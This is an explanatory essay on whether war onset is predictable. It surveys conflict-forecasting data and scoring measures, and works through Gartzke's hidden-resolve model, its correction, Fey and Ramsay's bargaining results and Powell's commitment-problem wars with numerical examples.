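# Can the outbreak of war be predicted, or is its timing effectively random?

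## What it means to call war predictable or random

Conflict forecasting is the part of political science that tries to predict where and when organised violence will break out. The ambition goes back at least to 1973, when J. David Singer, a pioneer of quantitative peace research, called prediction the field's "number one task". *Being Policy Relevant in Peace Research means Forecasting* (Hegre, Metternich and colleagues, 2017) recounts that Singer's generation lacked the theories and data for prediction and mostly gave it up. Interest grew again with the State Failure Task Force, a group of social scientists who have assessed the risk of conflict and instability for the US government since the 1990s.

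Other scholars doubt that the outbreak of war can be predicted very well. They argue that it depends on things like a leader's willingness to take losses, which outsiders cannot see and the leader has good reason to misstate. The decision to go to war may therefore look random to outsiders even when the leader has sensible reasons for it.

Much of the disagreement comes from using "predictable" and "random" loosely. A war can be predictable in one respect but not in another, and "random" sometimes means that the events themselves involve chance and sometimes only that the observer doesn't know enough to predict them.

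### What counts as a war, and when it starts

In a 2022 address, *One without the Other?*, the political scientist Kristian Skrede Gleditsch asks forecasters to name the event, the period and the probability in advance. He tells the story of a 2008 bet between Bryan Caplan and Raphael Frank on whether terrorism and riots would kill more than 500 people in France over the following ten years. In 2018 they could not agree on who had won. Caplan counted 256 deaths. Frank counted more than 500 by including the victims of a Germanwings flight that its co-pilot had crashed on French soil, along with many people killed by the police.

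Many forecasters use the definition of armed conflict from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP). Two sides, at least one of them the government of a state, must hold incompatible positions over government or territory, and armed force between them must cause at least 25 battle-related deaths in one calendar year. Civilians who die in crossfire or bombardment count towards the 25. UCDP calls the conflict a "war" if it causes at least 1,000 such deaths in a year. The older Correlates of War project, which Singer founded with Melvin Small, requires 1,000 battle-related deaths within twelve months. Sarkees explains in *The COW Typology of War* that the project counts only military deaths, and that an inter-state war must involve regular armed forces of recognised states on both sides.

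The threshold used to define war determines which events there are to predict. Uppsala University recorded 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, more than in any other year in its data, which start in 1946. Thirteen of the 65 reached 1,000 deaths. Eight of the 65 were between states, up from two in 2023.

Onset means the start of an armed conflict, as opposed to its continuation, and it is harder to date than it sounds. Pettersson's (2026) *UCDP/PRIO Armed Conflict Dataset Codebook* gives each conflict two start dates: the day of the first battle-related death, and the day an episode of fighting reached its 25th death in a year. In the conflict over Eritrea, the first deaths came in September 1961, but the fighting did not reach 25 deaths in a year until three years later. If the record is too thin to date the 25th death, the coders enter 31 December. A conflict that stops for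 a full year and then resumes gets a new episode, with a new date. Because deaths are counted by calendar year, thirty between June and September make a conflict, while thirty between November and February do not if neither year reaches 25 on its own. Tests of whether wars begin at random moments use dates like these, so part of the scatter comes from the coding rules.

### Where, when, whether it goes on, and how deadly it gets

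A forecaster can try to predict where a conflict will occur, when it will start, whether it will persist or how many people it will kill. Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others.

*Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025), a study from a German military university's early-warning centre, concludes that current systems are much better at identifying places at risk than at predicting when violence will erupt there. This is partly because measures such as a country's wealth or political institutions change slowly. They look much the same in the month before a war as in the month it starts, so they cannot be used to pick out a date. *The Raleigh Report* (2025), ACLED's newsletter on conflict data, argues that no model improves on a casual observer's guess that India and Pakistan will fight soon, and that the timing depends on matters inside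 the two countries. Uppsala's list for 2025 does include a conflict between India and Pakistan, but the guess did not specify a date.

Predicting whether fighting will continue is a separate problem. Last month's fighting strongly predicts next month's, and Chadefaux and Schincariol (2025), in *Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization*, argue that the most reliable forecasts often come from autoregressive models, which predict future violence from recent violence alone. A single overall score is therefore hard to interpret, because a model can score well by correctly predicting that a country at war will still be at war next month, even if its forecasts for countries at peace are useless.

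Knowing the kind of conflict may not help predict its death toll. Kushwaha, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Common indicators hurt armed conflict prediction*, sorted 5,659 chains of violent events in Africa by 22 background indicators, such as rainfall and roads, and found three types: major unrest, local conflict, and sporadic or spillover violence. Knowing a conflict's type either made forecasts of its size worse or added nothing. They also present this as a warning about labels like "civil war" and "interstate war", but their test didn't cover those labels, since they derived the types from the indicators without using the usual political categories.

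### Chance and ignorance

Suppose a leader decides on 1 January to attack a neighbour on 17 March and tells nobody. The date is fixed, but people who all reason well should still give very different odds of an attack that day, depending on what they know.

| Observer | What the observer knows | Probability of an attack on 17 March |
|---|---|---|
| The leader | The date | 1 |
| A supply officer | The attack comes some time in March | 1 in 31, about 3.2% |
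| A foreign analyst | The attack comes some time this year | 1 in 365, about 0.27% |
| An outside forecaster | Leaders in this position attack in about 5% of years | About 0.014% |

The plan is the same in every row of the table, and nobody has made a mistake. Each person's probability reflects the information they have.

Statisticians call uncertainty *aleatoric* if it comes from a chance process, so that more data would not remove it, and *epistemic* if better data or a better model could in principle remove it. The outside forecaster's uncertainty about 17 March is wholly epistemic, but in practice it is like aleatoric uncertainty as long as the leader keeps quiet. Mittermaier and colleagues suggest that some of the apparent randomness of real conflict may likewise come from missing data on the motivations of key actors.

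A third description is therefore useful. An event is *effectively stochastic* relative to a body of information if someone who has only that information cannot distinguish it from chance, whatever its underlying causes. Let Y be 1 if a war starts in a given period and 0 if it does not, and let I be what the observer knows. The best possible forecast is P(Y = 1 | I), the probability of an onset given I. If that probability is the same for every period, the timing is effectively stochastic for that observer. It may still be partly predictable for someone with more information, such as a spy in the leader's office.

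Information can also make the timing of a war only partly predictable. The foreign analyst correctly predicts the year but cannot tell which day in it is more likely than another. Even the leader's certainty is conditional, because a coup, a storm or a sudden concession could stop the attack. Such events may be truly random, or they may only seem random because somebody lacked information, and the same question can be asked about their causes. Forecasters don't need to settle it, because their accuracy depends on the information they can get.

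### How to score a forecast

The *base rate* is how often an event happens in a class of cases, and it depends heavily on the class. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), a paper on a forecasting model, reports that 77 countries, or 40%, had at least one conflict death between August 2024 and July 2025. Mittermaier and colleagues divided Africa and the Middle East into 13,110 squares, half a degree on a side, and counted each square in each month as a separate case. Under 0.4% of these cases had deaths from state-based conflict. Someone who predicted no such deaths every time would be right more than 99.6% of the time but would miss every case where they occurred.

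The *hazard rate* is the probability that a conflict starts in the next period, given that it has not yet started. If it stays at 2% a year, the chance of ten years without an onset is 0.98^10, or about 82%, and the chance of an onset in the following year is still 2% however long peace has lasted. A hazard can also rise over time. For the foreign analyst who knows only that the attack will come this year, the daily hazard starts at 1 in 365. If nothing has happened by the morning of 22 December, ten days remain and the hazard is 1 in 10.

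A statistical model splits an outcome into a part that its variables explain and a remainder, called the *error term*. The error term combines the effects of omitted causes, bad measurements and any pure chance. When it is large, the model explains little, but researchers cannot tell from its size alone which of these is responsible.

Three measures of accuracy come up throughout the forecasting literature.

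*Calibration* measures how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If the forecaster is well calibrated, war should break out in about one in ten of the cases given a 10% probability. A forecaster who gives every case the base rate is perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts don't show which cases are more likely to lead to war.

*AUC*, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen case with an onset above a randomly chosen case without one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Only the order matters, so doubling all of a model's probabilities would not change its AUC.

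The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of a 10% chance of war scores 0.81 if war breaks out and 0.01 if it does not.

AUC and the Brier score make forecasts of rare events look better than they are. If war breaks out in ten of 1,000 cases, a warning system that catches eight of the ten and also flags a tenth of the cases without an onset has a respectable AUC of 0.85, but it raises 99 false alarms along with its eight correct warnings. Forecasting a 1% chance of war in every case takes no skill, yet it gives a Brier score of 0.0099, very close to the perfect score of zero.

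### Four positions

Few writers say that wars are *random in principle*. Cirillo and Taleb (2015) come closest in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*. They argue that the very destructive conflicts of the last five or six centuries probably follow a Poisson process, meaning that they arrive independently of one another at a constant average rate, and that this supports seeing wars as "randomly distributed accidents over time". This view requires merging related conflicts into one and believing that a single process generates wars, which they do not assume. A Poisson pattern also would not show what causes wars. If many leaders each secretly chose a date for private reasons, without regard to the others, their wars would together produce much the same pattern.

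On the view that war is *random to outsiders*, the facts that decide whether war breaks out exist, but forecasters do not have them. War could therefore look random even if nothing about it happened by chance. *War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke 1999), the best-known argument of this kind, holds that even the participants cannot observe beforehand what will decide between war and peace.

Others hold that conflict is *systematic but poorly measured*. Governments misreport statistics, figures for a single district or month often do not exist, and records of violence depend on what journalists could reach and thought worth printing. *Conflict forecasting and its limits* (Chadefaux, 2017) argues that if models, data or assumptions are to blame for poor forecasts, forecasts should improve step by step. If they stall while the data improve, that counts against this view and in favour of the previous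 one. The two views differ on whether anyone can collect the missing facts, since a leader planning a war has every motive to hide its date, while nobody has a motive to hide rainfall.

The most confident camp holds that conflict is systematic and can already be forecast. In 2017, Hegre and colleagues described "enormous progress" and forecasts in almost real time that governments could use. Gleditsch gives a more modest example from joint work with Halvard Buhaug and Lars-Erik Cederman. The three trained models on the years 1960 to 1999 and then tried to predict the civil wars that began between 2000 and 2009. A model built on standard country-level measures identified four of the 26 onsets, and one that added inequality between groups identified eight.

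A person can hold more than one of these positions, each for a different target. In reply to Gartzke, Gleditsch argues roughly that it may be indeterminate whether two states already in a crisis will reach a deal, but that there are regular patterns in which pairs of states keep getting into crises.

Gleditsch had already responded, in his 2017 retrospective *Ornithology and varieties of conflict*, to critics who cited the field's failure to foresee the end of the Cold War. He borrows Nassim Taleb's term "black swan" for a rare and transforming surprise, and points out that white swans, the ordinary events, are far more common. Failing to foresee an event that happens once in a generation is little evidence of how well one can foresee events that happen every year. Recurrent clashes in a relationship already prone to them are much easier to predict than new wars that surprise everybody.

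The argument is sound, but the reverse is also true, and success in predicting white swans is little evidence that black ones can be predicted. In Gleditsch's own example, Nathaniel Beck, Gary King and Langche Zeng in 2000 trained a neural network on disputes between states from 1947 to 1985 and tested it on 1986 to 1989. The network gave 16.9% of the conflicts in the test years a probability above one half, while the older statistical models had done so for none. But according to Gleditsch, the conflicts it identified were fairly obscure, typically new incidents in ongoing territorial disputes, and nothing like a modern Cuban Missile Crisis.

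## Why hidden resolve could make war a matter of chance

The case for thinking that war looks random from outside starts with the damage war does. Two governments in a dispute both know that a war would kill people and destroy wealth. Whatever the outcome, both would be better off agreeing to it without fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) identifies the central puzzle about war as why governments sometimes fail to reach such a deal.

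Wars may happen because leaders are irrational, or because leaders collect the gains while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. Fearon thought the second explanation matters a great deal in practice, but he set both aside to ask whether war could break out even between governments that sensibly weigh its losses and risks for the whole country. Most of the usual explanations don't show that it could. The lack of a world government, for example, explains why states are free to fight, but not why they would choose something so wasteful. It also isn't enough for a leader to expect a war's gains to exceed its losses, since the leader should still prefer to get the same gains by treaty.

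Gartzke illustrates the puzzle with an example adapted from Fearon's. Two states are arguing over something worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning all of it in a war, but each would lose 20 by fighting, whoever wins. Fighting is therefore worth 50 − 20 = 30 to each side, and both should prefer any division that gives each at least 31.

Fearon concluded that sensible governments can fail to find such a deal for two main reasons. He found a third, that some prizes cannot be divided, less convincing because the winner can usually compensate the loser in other ways. The first main reason is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal both sides prefer to war fails because one side will later have reason to break it. The second is *private information*, what one side knows about its own strength or resolve but its rival does not. *Resolve* is a side's willingness to bear the costs of fighting.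 In the example, a government has high resolve if war would cost it less than 20.

Private information would do little harm if governments told each other the truth, but every government has a reason to exaggerate. If a government that would accept 35 can persuade its rival that it would rather fight than take less than 45, it gets 45. Its rival therefore has reason to discount whatever it says, even when it is being honest. Fearon argued that a government may have no way to show how determined it is without running a real risk of war.

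Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, give an example of hidden resolve and one of hidden strength. In the 1930s the British Foreign Office had a fairly good idea of Germany's armaments but didn't know how far Hitler would go to get the territory he wanted. In 1973 Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would defend itself but didn't know how well its army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts.

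### From hidden information to a coin toss

Hidden information explains how a war between sensible governments is possible, but not why a particular war happens, because governments are always hiding things from each other and are usually at peace. Gartzke argues that nobody can tell beforehand which crises will end in war.

1. Rivals act on everything they know about each other. If a state knows that its rival is strong or determined, it offers the rival more. Such facts change the terms of the deal, but they give neither side a reason to fight.
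2. What rivals do not know cannot guide their decisions.
3. Their beliefs about each other are right on average. A government that kept underestimating its rivals would get into needless wars, and one that kept overestimating them would make needless concessions. A rational government would correct either habit.
4. The mistakes that remain are therefore peculiar to each case and follow no pattern.
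5. War breaks out when a mistake of this kind leads a state to demand more than its rival will accept. So nobody can predict which crises will end in war.

Gartzke compares a government to an archer who has allowed for everything that regularly affects an arrow's flight. The arrows still scatter, but not consistently to one side. He also draws a comparison with the stock market, where today's price already reflects the news traders have, so tomorrow's change in price comes from news that nobody has yet.

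Gartzke adds that hidden information cannot always lead to war. If it did, any government that preferred a deal would reveal its true position to avoid fighting. The conditions that precede wars must therefore also precede crises that end peacefully, which he calls a "shadow sample" of the wars. He concludes that states in such conditions should "fight about as often as they do not", and that explaining a single war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. This is a problem for historians who study a few wars closely, because even if they correctly identify the conditions that led to those wars, the same conditions will have ended in peace elsewhere.

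Gartzke accepted that war is partly predictable. Most pairs of states have no quarrel worth fighting over, or no means of fighting, so a forecaster can safely rule them out. He thought theories of war could identify these pairs well and described the theories as predictors of peace. He also accepted that some pairs are better than others at showing their resolve without fighting, and that these pairs should fight less. The coin toss applies only to states already willing and able to fight.

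The argument also applies only to wars that result from hidden information. Gartzke thought that wars caused by commitment problems would be rare and very destructive, though the political scientist Robert Powell (2006) suggests that commitment problems may make up for some of the weaknesses of explanations based on information. The argument covers whether a crisis ends in war, but not when the crisis begins or how long it lasts, so on its own it cannot show that the dates of wars are random.

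### Working through the model

Gartzke backed up his argument with a small mathematical model. State A and state B are again disputing a prize of 100 that each has an even chance of winning in a war. War would cost A 20, and both sides know this. B's cost, c, is hidden from A, which knows only that it is equally likely to be anything between 0 and some maximum, C, of no more than 50. A demands a share, d, for itself, and B either accepts the remainder or goes to war.

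B gets 100 − d if it accepts and can expect 50 − c if it fights, so it fights when c is less than d − 50. If A demands 60, for example, B is left with 40 and will fight if c is less than 10.

In his original proof, Gartzke had A demand the most that a B with the average cost would accept. The average cost is C/2, so A demands 50 + C/2. Half of all possible Bs have a lower cost and reject this demand, so the chance of war is 50%, whatever C is.

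The proof left out A's own cost of war, an error that Gartzke himself helped to correct four years later in *Testing War in the Error Term* (Coletta and Gartzke 2003). Suppose that C is 40. Under the original proof, A demands 70. Half the time it gets 70, and half the time it gets a war worth 30, so on average it gets 50. But A could get 50 for certain, with no risk of war, by proposing an even split, which every possible B would accept.

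To find A's best demand, start with the chance of war, which is the chance that c is less than d − 50. Since c is equally likely to be anything from 0 to C, this is (d − 50)/C. A's expected payoff is the chance of war times the 30 it gets from war, plus the chance of peace times its demand:

U(d) = [(d − 50)/C] × 30 + [1 − (d − 50)/C] × d

It is easier to see what is going on if x stands for the amount A demands beyond an even split, so that d = 50 + x. The payoff then simplifies to

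U = 50 + x − (x/C)(20 + x)

On average, A gets the 50 + x it asks for, minus the chance of rejection, x/C, times what it loses if rejected. That loss is 20 + x, because A gets 30 from war instead of 50 + x.

Raising x slightly brings in 1 for each unit of increase, and it raises the expected loss by (20 + 2x)/C. A should keep raising its demand until these are equal:

1 = (20 + 2x)/C, so x = C/2 − 10

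A's best demand is therefore 40 + C/2, which is 10 less than in the original proof. The chance of war is x/C, or

1/2 − 10/C

If C is 40, A demands 60 and the chance of war is 25%. If C is 50, A demands 65 and the chance is 30%. If C is 20 or less, A does best by proposing an even split, and there is no war.

By the same steps, if war costs A an amount a, the chance of war is 1/2 − a/(2C), or zero if that is negative.

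| A's cost of war | B's cost between 0 and 20 | B's cost between 0 and 40 | B's cost between 0 and 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 25% | 37.5% | 40% |
| 20 | 0% | 25% | 30% |
| 30 | 0% | 12.5% | 20% |
| 40 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

The chance of war is 50 percent only in the top row, where war costs A nothing, and even that result depends on all of B's possible costs being equally likely. If higher costs were more likely, in direct proportion to their size, the same calculation would give a one in three chance of war.

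### What the correction changes

The outcome of a single crisis is still uncertain. With C at 40, A should expect about 25 wars in a hundred such crises, but neither A nor an outsider who knows only what A knows can tell in advance which ones will end in war.

B, however, can tell whether there will be a war, because it knows its own cost and enough about A to work out that A will demand 60. If its cost is below 10, B knows before A says anything that there will be a war. War in this model is effectively random for A and for outsiders, but not for B. Gartzke wrote that even the participants cannot observe what leads to war. This is too strong for his own example, although he did allow that someone with access to a state's private information might be able to predict its wars.

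The correction also undermines the claim that facts known to both sides stop affecting the risk of war once the sides have acted on them. Both sides know what war would cost A, and A takes that cost fully into account in its demand. Yet if the cost rises from 20 to 30, with C at 40, the chance of war falls from 25% to 12.5%.

States can judge their rivals correctly on average without war breaking out half the time. When A demands 60, for example, it correctly expects a 25% chance of war. Gartzke had argued that states in these conditions must be misjudging their rivals if they fought more or less than half the time. But suppose Gartzke's archer is shooting beside a river and loses any arrow that drifts to the right. A sensible archer would aim a little to the left, so most of the misses would be on the left, however well the archer judged the wind.

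The risk of war therefore varies from one crisis to another, and it depends partly on things that outsiders can estimate. They can roughly estimate what a challenger would lose in a war and look for signs of how uncertain the two sides are about each other. Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa (2026) point out in *Learning When to Fight* that several researchers have used a leader's time in office as a measure of this uncertainty, presumably because other governments know less about a newcomer. Such estimates could help a forecaster distinguish a crisis with a 10% risk from one with a 40% risk, which the coin-toss version did not allow. The forecaster still could not predict which of two crises with a 25% risk would end in war.

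Coletta and Gartzke concluded, more pessimistically, that the theory had become harder to test. The original version predicted that about half of the crises that met the conditions for war would lead to one, and researchers could check this against a large number of crises. After the correction, the predicted share depends on A's costs and on the whole range of B's possible costs, and nobody can measure these well enough to say what the share should be.

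Even predicting the direction of an effect is risky. If war costs democracies more than other states, the formula seems to imply that they should start fewer wars, but democracies may also face rivals whose costs are harder to guess, which could cancel the effect. If A's cost rises from 20 to 25 while C rises from 40 to 50, the chance of war stays at 25%. A researcher who compared the two groups of states would find no difference and might wrongly conclude that costs don't matter.

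The correction removes the reason for expecting a coin toss, but it doesn't show that forecasters can do much better than one. How well they can do depends on how much the risk of war differs among real crises, which can't be determined from a model alone.

### How much depends on the rules of bargaining

In the model, A chooses to risk war. It could always have peace by proposing an even split, but it asks for more because the chance of a larger share is worth some danger.

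It also matters a great deal that A gets only one offer. Suppose that C is 40 and B has just rejected the demand for 60. A now knows that B's cost is below 10. A war would be worth 30 to A and at most 50 to B, while an even split would give them 50 each. Unless war would cost B nothing, both would gain by negotiating again, but the rules of the model don't let them.

Real governments can usually talk again, and they can bargain in many ways, so Fey and Ramsay looked for results that hold under every possible bargaining procedure. They used the revelation principle, a theorem from economics. It shows that for any procedure, a simple one could produce the same outcome by having each side report its private information, with no reason to lie. If no such simple procedure can guarantee peace, then no procedure can.

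Fey and Ramsay found that hidden costs alone do not make a risk of war unavoidable. If both sides know the odds of winning, an arbitrator could propose dividing the prize according to those odds. In the example this is an even split, and both sides would accept it whatever their costs. But under this division, a determined government gets no more than a timid one. Fey and Ramsay prove that any procedure in which a government can do better by being more resolved must carry some chance of war.

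Hidden *strength* is harder to deal with. Suppose that each side might be strong or weak, and that a strong government on either side would expect a 70% chance of winning. A settlement that guarantees peace must be good enough for two strong governments, because weak ones will pretend to be strong. If the prize is worth 100, two strong governments would together expect to win 140. Unless their combined war costs are at least 40, no procedure can satisfy both, and some risk of war remains. Fey and Ramsay (2007), in a draft of *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, also considered the case where each side knows only what war is worth to itself and that war is wasteful overall. If all possible combinations of the two sides' values for war are equally likely, no procedure can rule out war.

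The danger in a crisis therefore depends on how the two sides are negotiating as well as on what they are hiding. Forecasters can often see part of the negotiation, such as whether the two governments are still talking and whether they have agreed to a mediator.

### Can both sides expect to gain from a war?

Gartzke's argument requires governments to be right about their rivals on average. But an old view, associated with the historian Geoffrey Blainey, holds that wars begin when both sides are confident of getting more by fighting than by negotiating, which means at least one side is wrong. In *Mutual Optimism and War*, Fey and Ramsay (2007) asked whether two rational governments could both become this confident just because each had good news about its own forces that the other hadn't heard.

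The argument starts with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die, look only at their own, and decide whether to play. If both agree, the player with the higher number wins what the other loses, and both pay a small fee. If either declines, nothing happens.

Alice might plan to play if she rolls a 4, 5 or 6, since she would probably win. But Bob can reason the same way, so he will play only if he has at least a 4. Alice then can't win with a 4, so she should play only with a 5 or 6. Bob can work this out too and will also wait for a 5 or 6, so a 5 can at best tie. That leaves only a 6, but if both players wait for a 6, they are certain to tie and lose the fee. So neither should play, whatever they roll.

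Fey and Ramsay prove a general version of this for war. They assume that the two governments start from the same beliefs and differ only because of what each has since learned. They also assume that war happens only if both choose to fight, that either could still settle instead, and that both can see war coming. Under these conditions, mutual optimism cannot lead rational governments to war, because each side should become less confident when it sees that its rival is willing to fight.

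The result holds even if leaders are somewhat irrational. There is still no war of this kind if they ignore unwelcome information or fail to draw the obvious conclusion when an expected warning doesn't arrive. But the result can fail if the two sides start with different beliefs that private information doesn't explain.

The wars in Gartzke's model are different, because A does not expect to gain from the war it gets. It gambled that B was less determined, and was wrong. The theorem is logic rather than a study of leaders, so it doesn't show that real leaders are right on average. It does limit the possible explanations when two governments both went to war confident that they would gain. Either they had no way of settling at the last minute, one of them could start the war by itself, at least one of them was reasoning badly, or they started from different beliefs.

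If leaders reason badly in a consistent way, outsiders can predict war more easily. Suppose B's cost lies between 0 and 40, but A overestimates how much B fears war and thinks it lies between 0 and 50. A will demand 65 and expect a 30% chance of war, when the true chance is 15 in 40, or 37.5%. An analyst who knew about A's bias would make better forecasts than A's own government. Gartzke quotes a similar remark by Fearon that scholars can predict war better than leaders can only if leaders have serious biases.

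Evidence that leaders are regularly overconfident would therefore count against the view that war is random to outsiders only if outsiders could spot the overconfidence beforehand. It is easy to call a leader overconfident after he has started a disastrous war. Gartzke similarly warns that researchers may be tempted to infer a state's resolve from the fact that it fought.

### When a government doesn't know its own strength

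The model also assumes that B knows how much a war would harm it. Governments are often unsure of this and try to find out. Gibilisco and colleagues mention Russia's 1999 Zapad military exercises, which were partly meant to help decide how aggressive the country's foreign policy should be. They also note that American administrations privately tried to gauge the political damage a war would do at home before the 1991 Gulf War and the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

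In the model, B starts out knowing no more about its own strength than A does. Before A makes its offer, B can secretly spend resources to find out how strong it is, so A doesn't know whether B has learned anything.

Their formulas apply to the example above, with A's cost at 20 and B's cost somewhere between 0 and 40. If B knows only that its cost averages 20, it expects war to be worth 30. A can demand 70 and leave B with 30, which B will just accept. But this offer also gives B the strongest reason to investigate its cost, because B is indifferent between accepting and fighting, and a little information could easily change its decision. If B finds out that its cost is below 20, it will fight.

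What happens next depends on how expensive it is for B to learn.

| What it costs B to learn its own war cost | How often B learns | A's demand | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1.25 | Always | 60 | 25% |
| 2.8 | 80% of the time | 65 | 30% |
| Just under 5 | About two-thirds of the time | Just under 70 | About 33% |
| More than 5 | Never | 70 | 0% |

If learning is easy, B always learns, and the result is the same as in Coletta and Gartzke's version. If learning is very hard, B stays ignorant and there is no war, even though A demands 70, which produced a 50% chance of war in Gartzke's original proof. War is most likely between these extremes. As learning gets harder, B does it less often, which should make war less likely, but A also demands more, which has a larger effect in the opposite direction.

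Gibilisco and colleagues find a different route to war when uncertainty about B's strength is very large compared with the costs of fighting. A then sees little point in making a generous offer to a B that knows how strong it is, because even that might not be enough. A sometimes makes a low offer that B would accept only if it had discovered that it was weak. If B hasn't investigated, it rejects the offer, and A has accidentally started a war. War would have been less likely if B had private information. For the same reason, greater uncertainty can sometimes make war less likely, by pushing B to find out that it is weak. This can happen only if the uncertainty is large, enough of it is about B's own costs rather than its odds of winning, and learning is moderately expensive.

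These results make uncertainty harder to use as a warning sign of war. Many researchers have looked for a simple positive correlation between uncertainty and war. Gibilisco and colleagues argue that such a correlation is hard to count as evidence for or against the bargaining theory, because governments consider the coming negotiations when they decide how much to find out.

Outsiders also don't know whether a government has investigated its own strength. In the example, raising B's cost of learning from 4.9 to 5.1 lowers the chance of war from about a third to zero. Real crises are unlikely to have such a sharp threshold, but a forecaster would have little hope of estimating the cost of a secret inquiry even roughly.

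## Causes of war that can be seen in advance

Under Fearon's other main explanation for war, the commitment problem, two governments can fight even if they know each other's strength, costs and aims exactly and agree about how the war would go. If many wars start this way, an outsider who could measure the same things might be able to predict them.

### A war with nothing hidden

Suppose states A and B are arguing over a province that yields 100 this year and 100 next year. A war this year would decide who gets the province for both years, and would cost each side 10. A would have an 80% chance of winning. But B is getting stronger, and A's chance will drop to 20% next year. Both sides know all of this.

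If A fights now, it can expect 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150.

B can offer A at most the whole 100 for peace this year. Next year B will be strong enough to get 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 by fighting over what is left, so it won't settle for less. That leaves A at most 30 next year, so its best possible peace is worth 130. A fights because it expects more than that from war now.

Both sides could do better than war, which gives A 150 and B 0.2 × 200 − 10 = 30. If A took everything this year and 55 next year, A would have 155 and B would have 45. B would gladly promise this today, but next year B could get 70 by breaking the promise, and no court could stop it.

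A smaller fall in A's chances would leave room for a deal.

| A's chance of winning this year | A's chance next year | What A gets by fighting now | The most A can get from peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 150 | 130 | War |
| 80% | 40% | 150 | 150 | A doesn't mind which |
| 70% | 30% | 130 | 140 | Peace |

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives a general rule. The surplus that peace would save is the total at stake minus what the two sides could secure by fighting now. War follows if the rising side's fighting value will grow by more than that surplus before the next round of bargaining. In the top row of the table, B's fighting value rises by 40, from 30 to 70, while peace saves only the 20 that the war would cost. In the bottom row, B's value rises by only 10, from 50 to 60, which is less than the 20 that peace saves, so the two sides can find a deal.

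A forecaster can also use the same figures to predict when the war will start. Suppose that A's chance of winning will stay at 80% for several years and then drop in a year that everyone knows. A has no reason to hurry, because B can give A 80 a year in the meantime, which is what A's strength is worth, and both sides would rather bear the costs of a war later than sooner. A's last good opportunity to fight is the year before the drop. A forecaster who knew the odds, the costs and the date of the drop would predict peace until then and war in that year. In the hidden-cost model, a forecaster who knew everything the two sides both knew could still say only that the risk was, for example, 25%.

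Fearon points out that the declining state in this kind of war fears the peace it will have to accept later, rather than a later attack. In his reading of the 1991 Gulf War, the worry was that Iraq would control enough oil to have a great deal of bargaining power, not that it would go on from Kuwait to invade the United States. He adds that anyone could have predicted that fewer competing sellers would raise oil prices, whatever they thought about Saddam Hussein's intentions.

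### Other promises that nobody can keep

Powell shows that several other routes to war work in much the same way.

One cause of war that can be seen in advance is the advantage of striking first. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would both prefer peace to a shoot-out, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose that the prize is 100, war costs each side 10, and whoever attacks first wins 65% of the time. Each side can then get 55 on average by attacking. No division of 100 gives both sides 55, so at least one of them always gains by attacking. If the attacker's chance of winning were only 55%, attacking would give each side just 45, and both would prefer an even split.

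Fearon doubted that the advantage of attacking first explains many wars by itself. European leaders in 1914 thought this advantage was big, but they had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. A danger that is always present also doesn't help forecasters predict when war will start. Fearon thought such advantages mainly make other causes more dangerous, by leaving fewer deals that both sides would keep.

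A quarrel over something that is itself a source of strength can also lead to war. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967. Giving up land of this kind makes the next demand harder to resist. In a model of Fearon's, this doesn't lead to war if strength changes smoothly with territory. The stronger side takes a little at a time, and the weaker side never finds it worthwhile to fight over the next piece. The danger of war arises when one concession, such as a mountain pass, changes the balance suddenly. In Powell's version, if war would destroy 10% of what the two sides are fighting over, that concession must shift the chance of winning by at least 11 percentage points to make war certain. If war would destroy 20%, the shift must be at least 25 points. An outsider with a map might have some idea of where such places are.

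The broken promise can also be between factions within a country. Suppose the faction in power gets 80% of whatever its country has, and 20% if it loses power. The country has an even chance of winning a war over a prize of 100, and the war would destroy a tenth of the prize. The faction has a 40% chance of staying in power if it keeps the peace and 90% if it wins a war. If the country loses, the faction gets nothing.

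A settlement that gives the country x is worth 0.4 × 0.8x + 0.6 × 0.2x = 0.44x to the faction. War is worth 0.5 × 90 × (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), or about 33, so the faction will refuse any settlement that gives its country less than about 76. The foreign rival could get 45 by fighting, so it will concede no more than 55, and the two countries go to war. The country as a whole would have been better off with any settlement above 45. The faction's opponents at home could prevent the war by promising it a fair share after a change of power, but the faction has no reason to believe them.

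Powell also considers a state that can deter a rival only by paying for a large army forever. Such a state may decide that one war would be cheaper. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". The United States didn't attack, so a forecaster who had read the letter and treated this motive as a strong sign of war would have been wrong.

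### Why such wars might be rare

Gartzke set commitment problems aside because he thought they explained few wars, mainly because they can show why a war starts but it's hard to see why such a war would stop. Suppose state A attacks a rising state B and ruins B's prospects. A will now be the stronger one in future, and it can't promise not to exploit that strength. If fear of a rival's future strength was reason enough to start the war, it should be reason enough to continue until one side can't fight any more.

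If the war ends in a settlement that both sides can trust, Gartzke asks why they couldn't have signed it at the start. Two governments with nothing hidden from each other should be able to foresee the settlement and skip the fighting. If they couldn't foresee it, something was uncertain, and the war is really a case of hidden information. If no such settlement exists, both sides should expect a terrible fight to the finish, which gives them a strong reason to avoid war. He also thinks governments could often get around the problem, for example by paying the vulnerable side in advance. He acknowledges that he has not counted such wars and is only asserting that they are rare.

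The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed, in a passage that Fearon quotes, that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, meaning one fought to stop a rival from becoming stronger. Gartzke answered that, for rational states, preventive wars and wars of conquest must be virtually the same.

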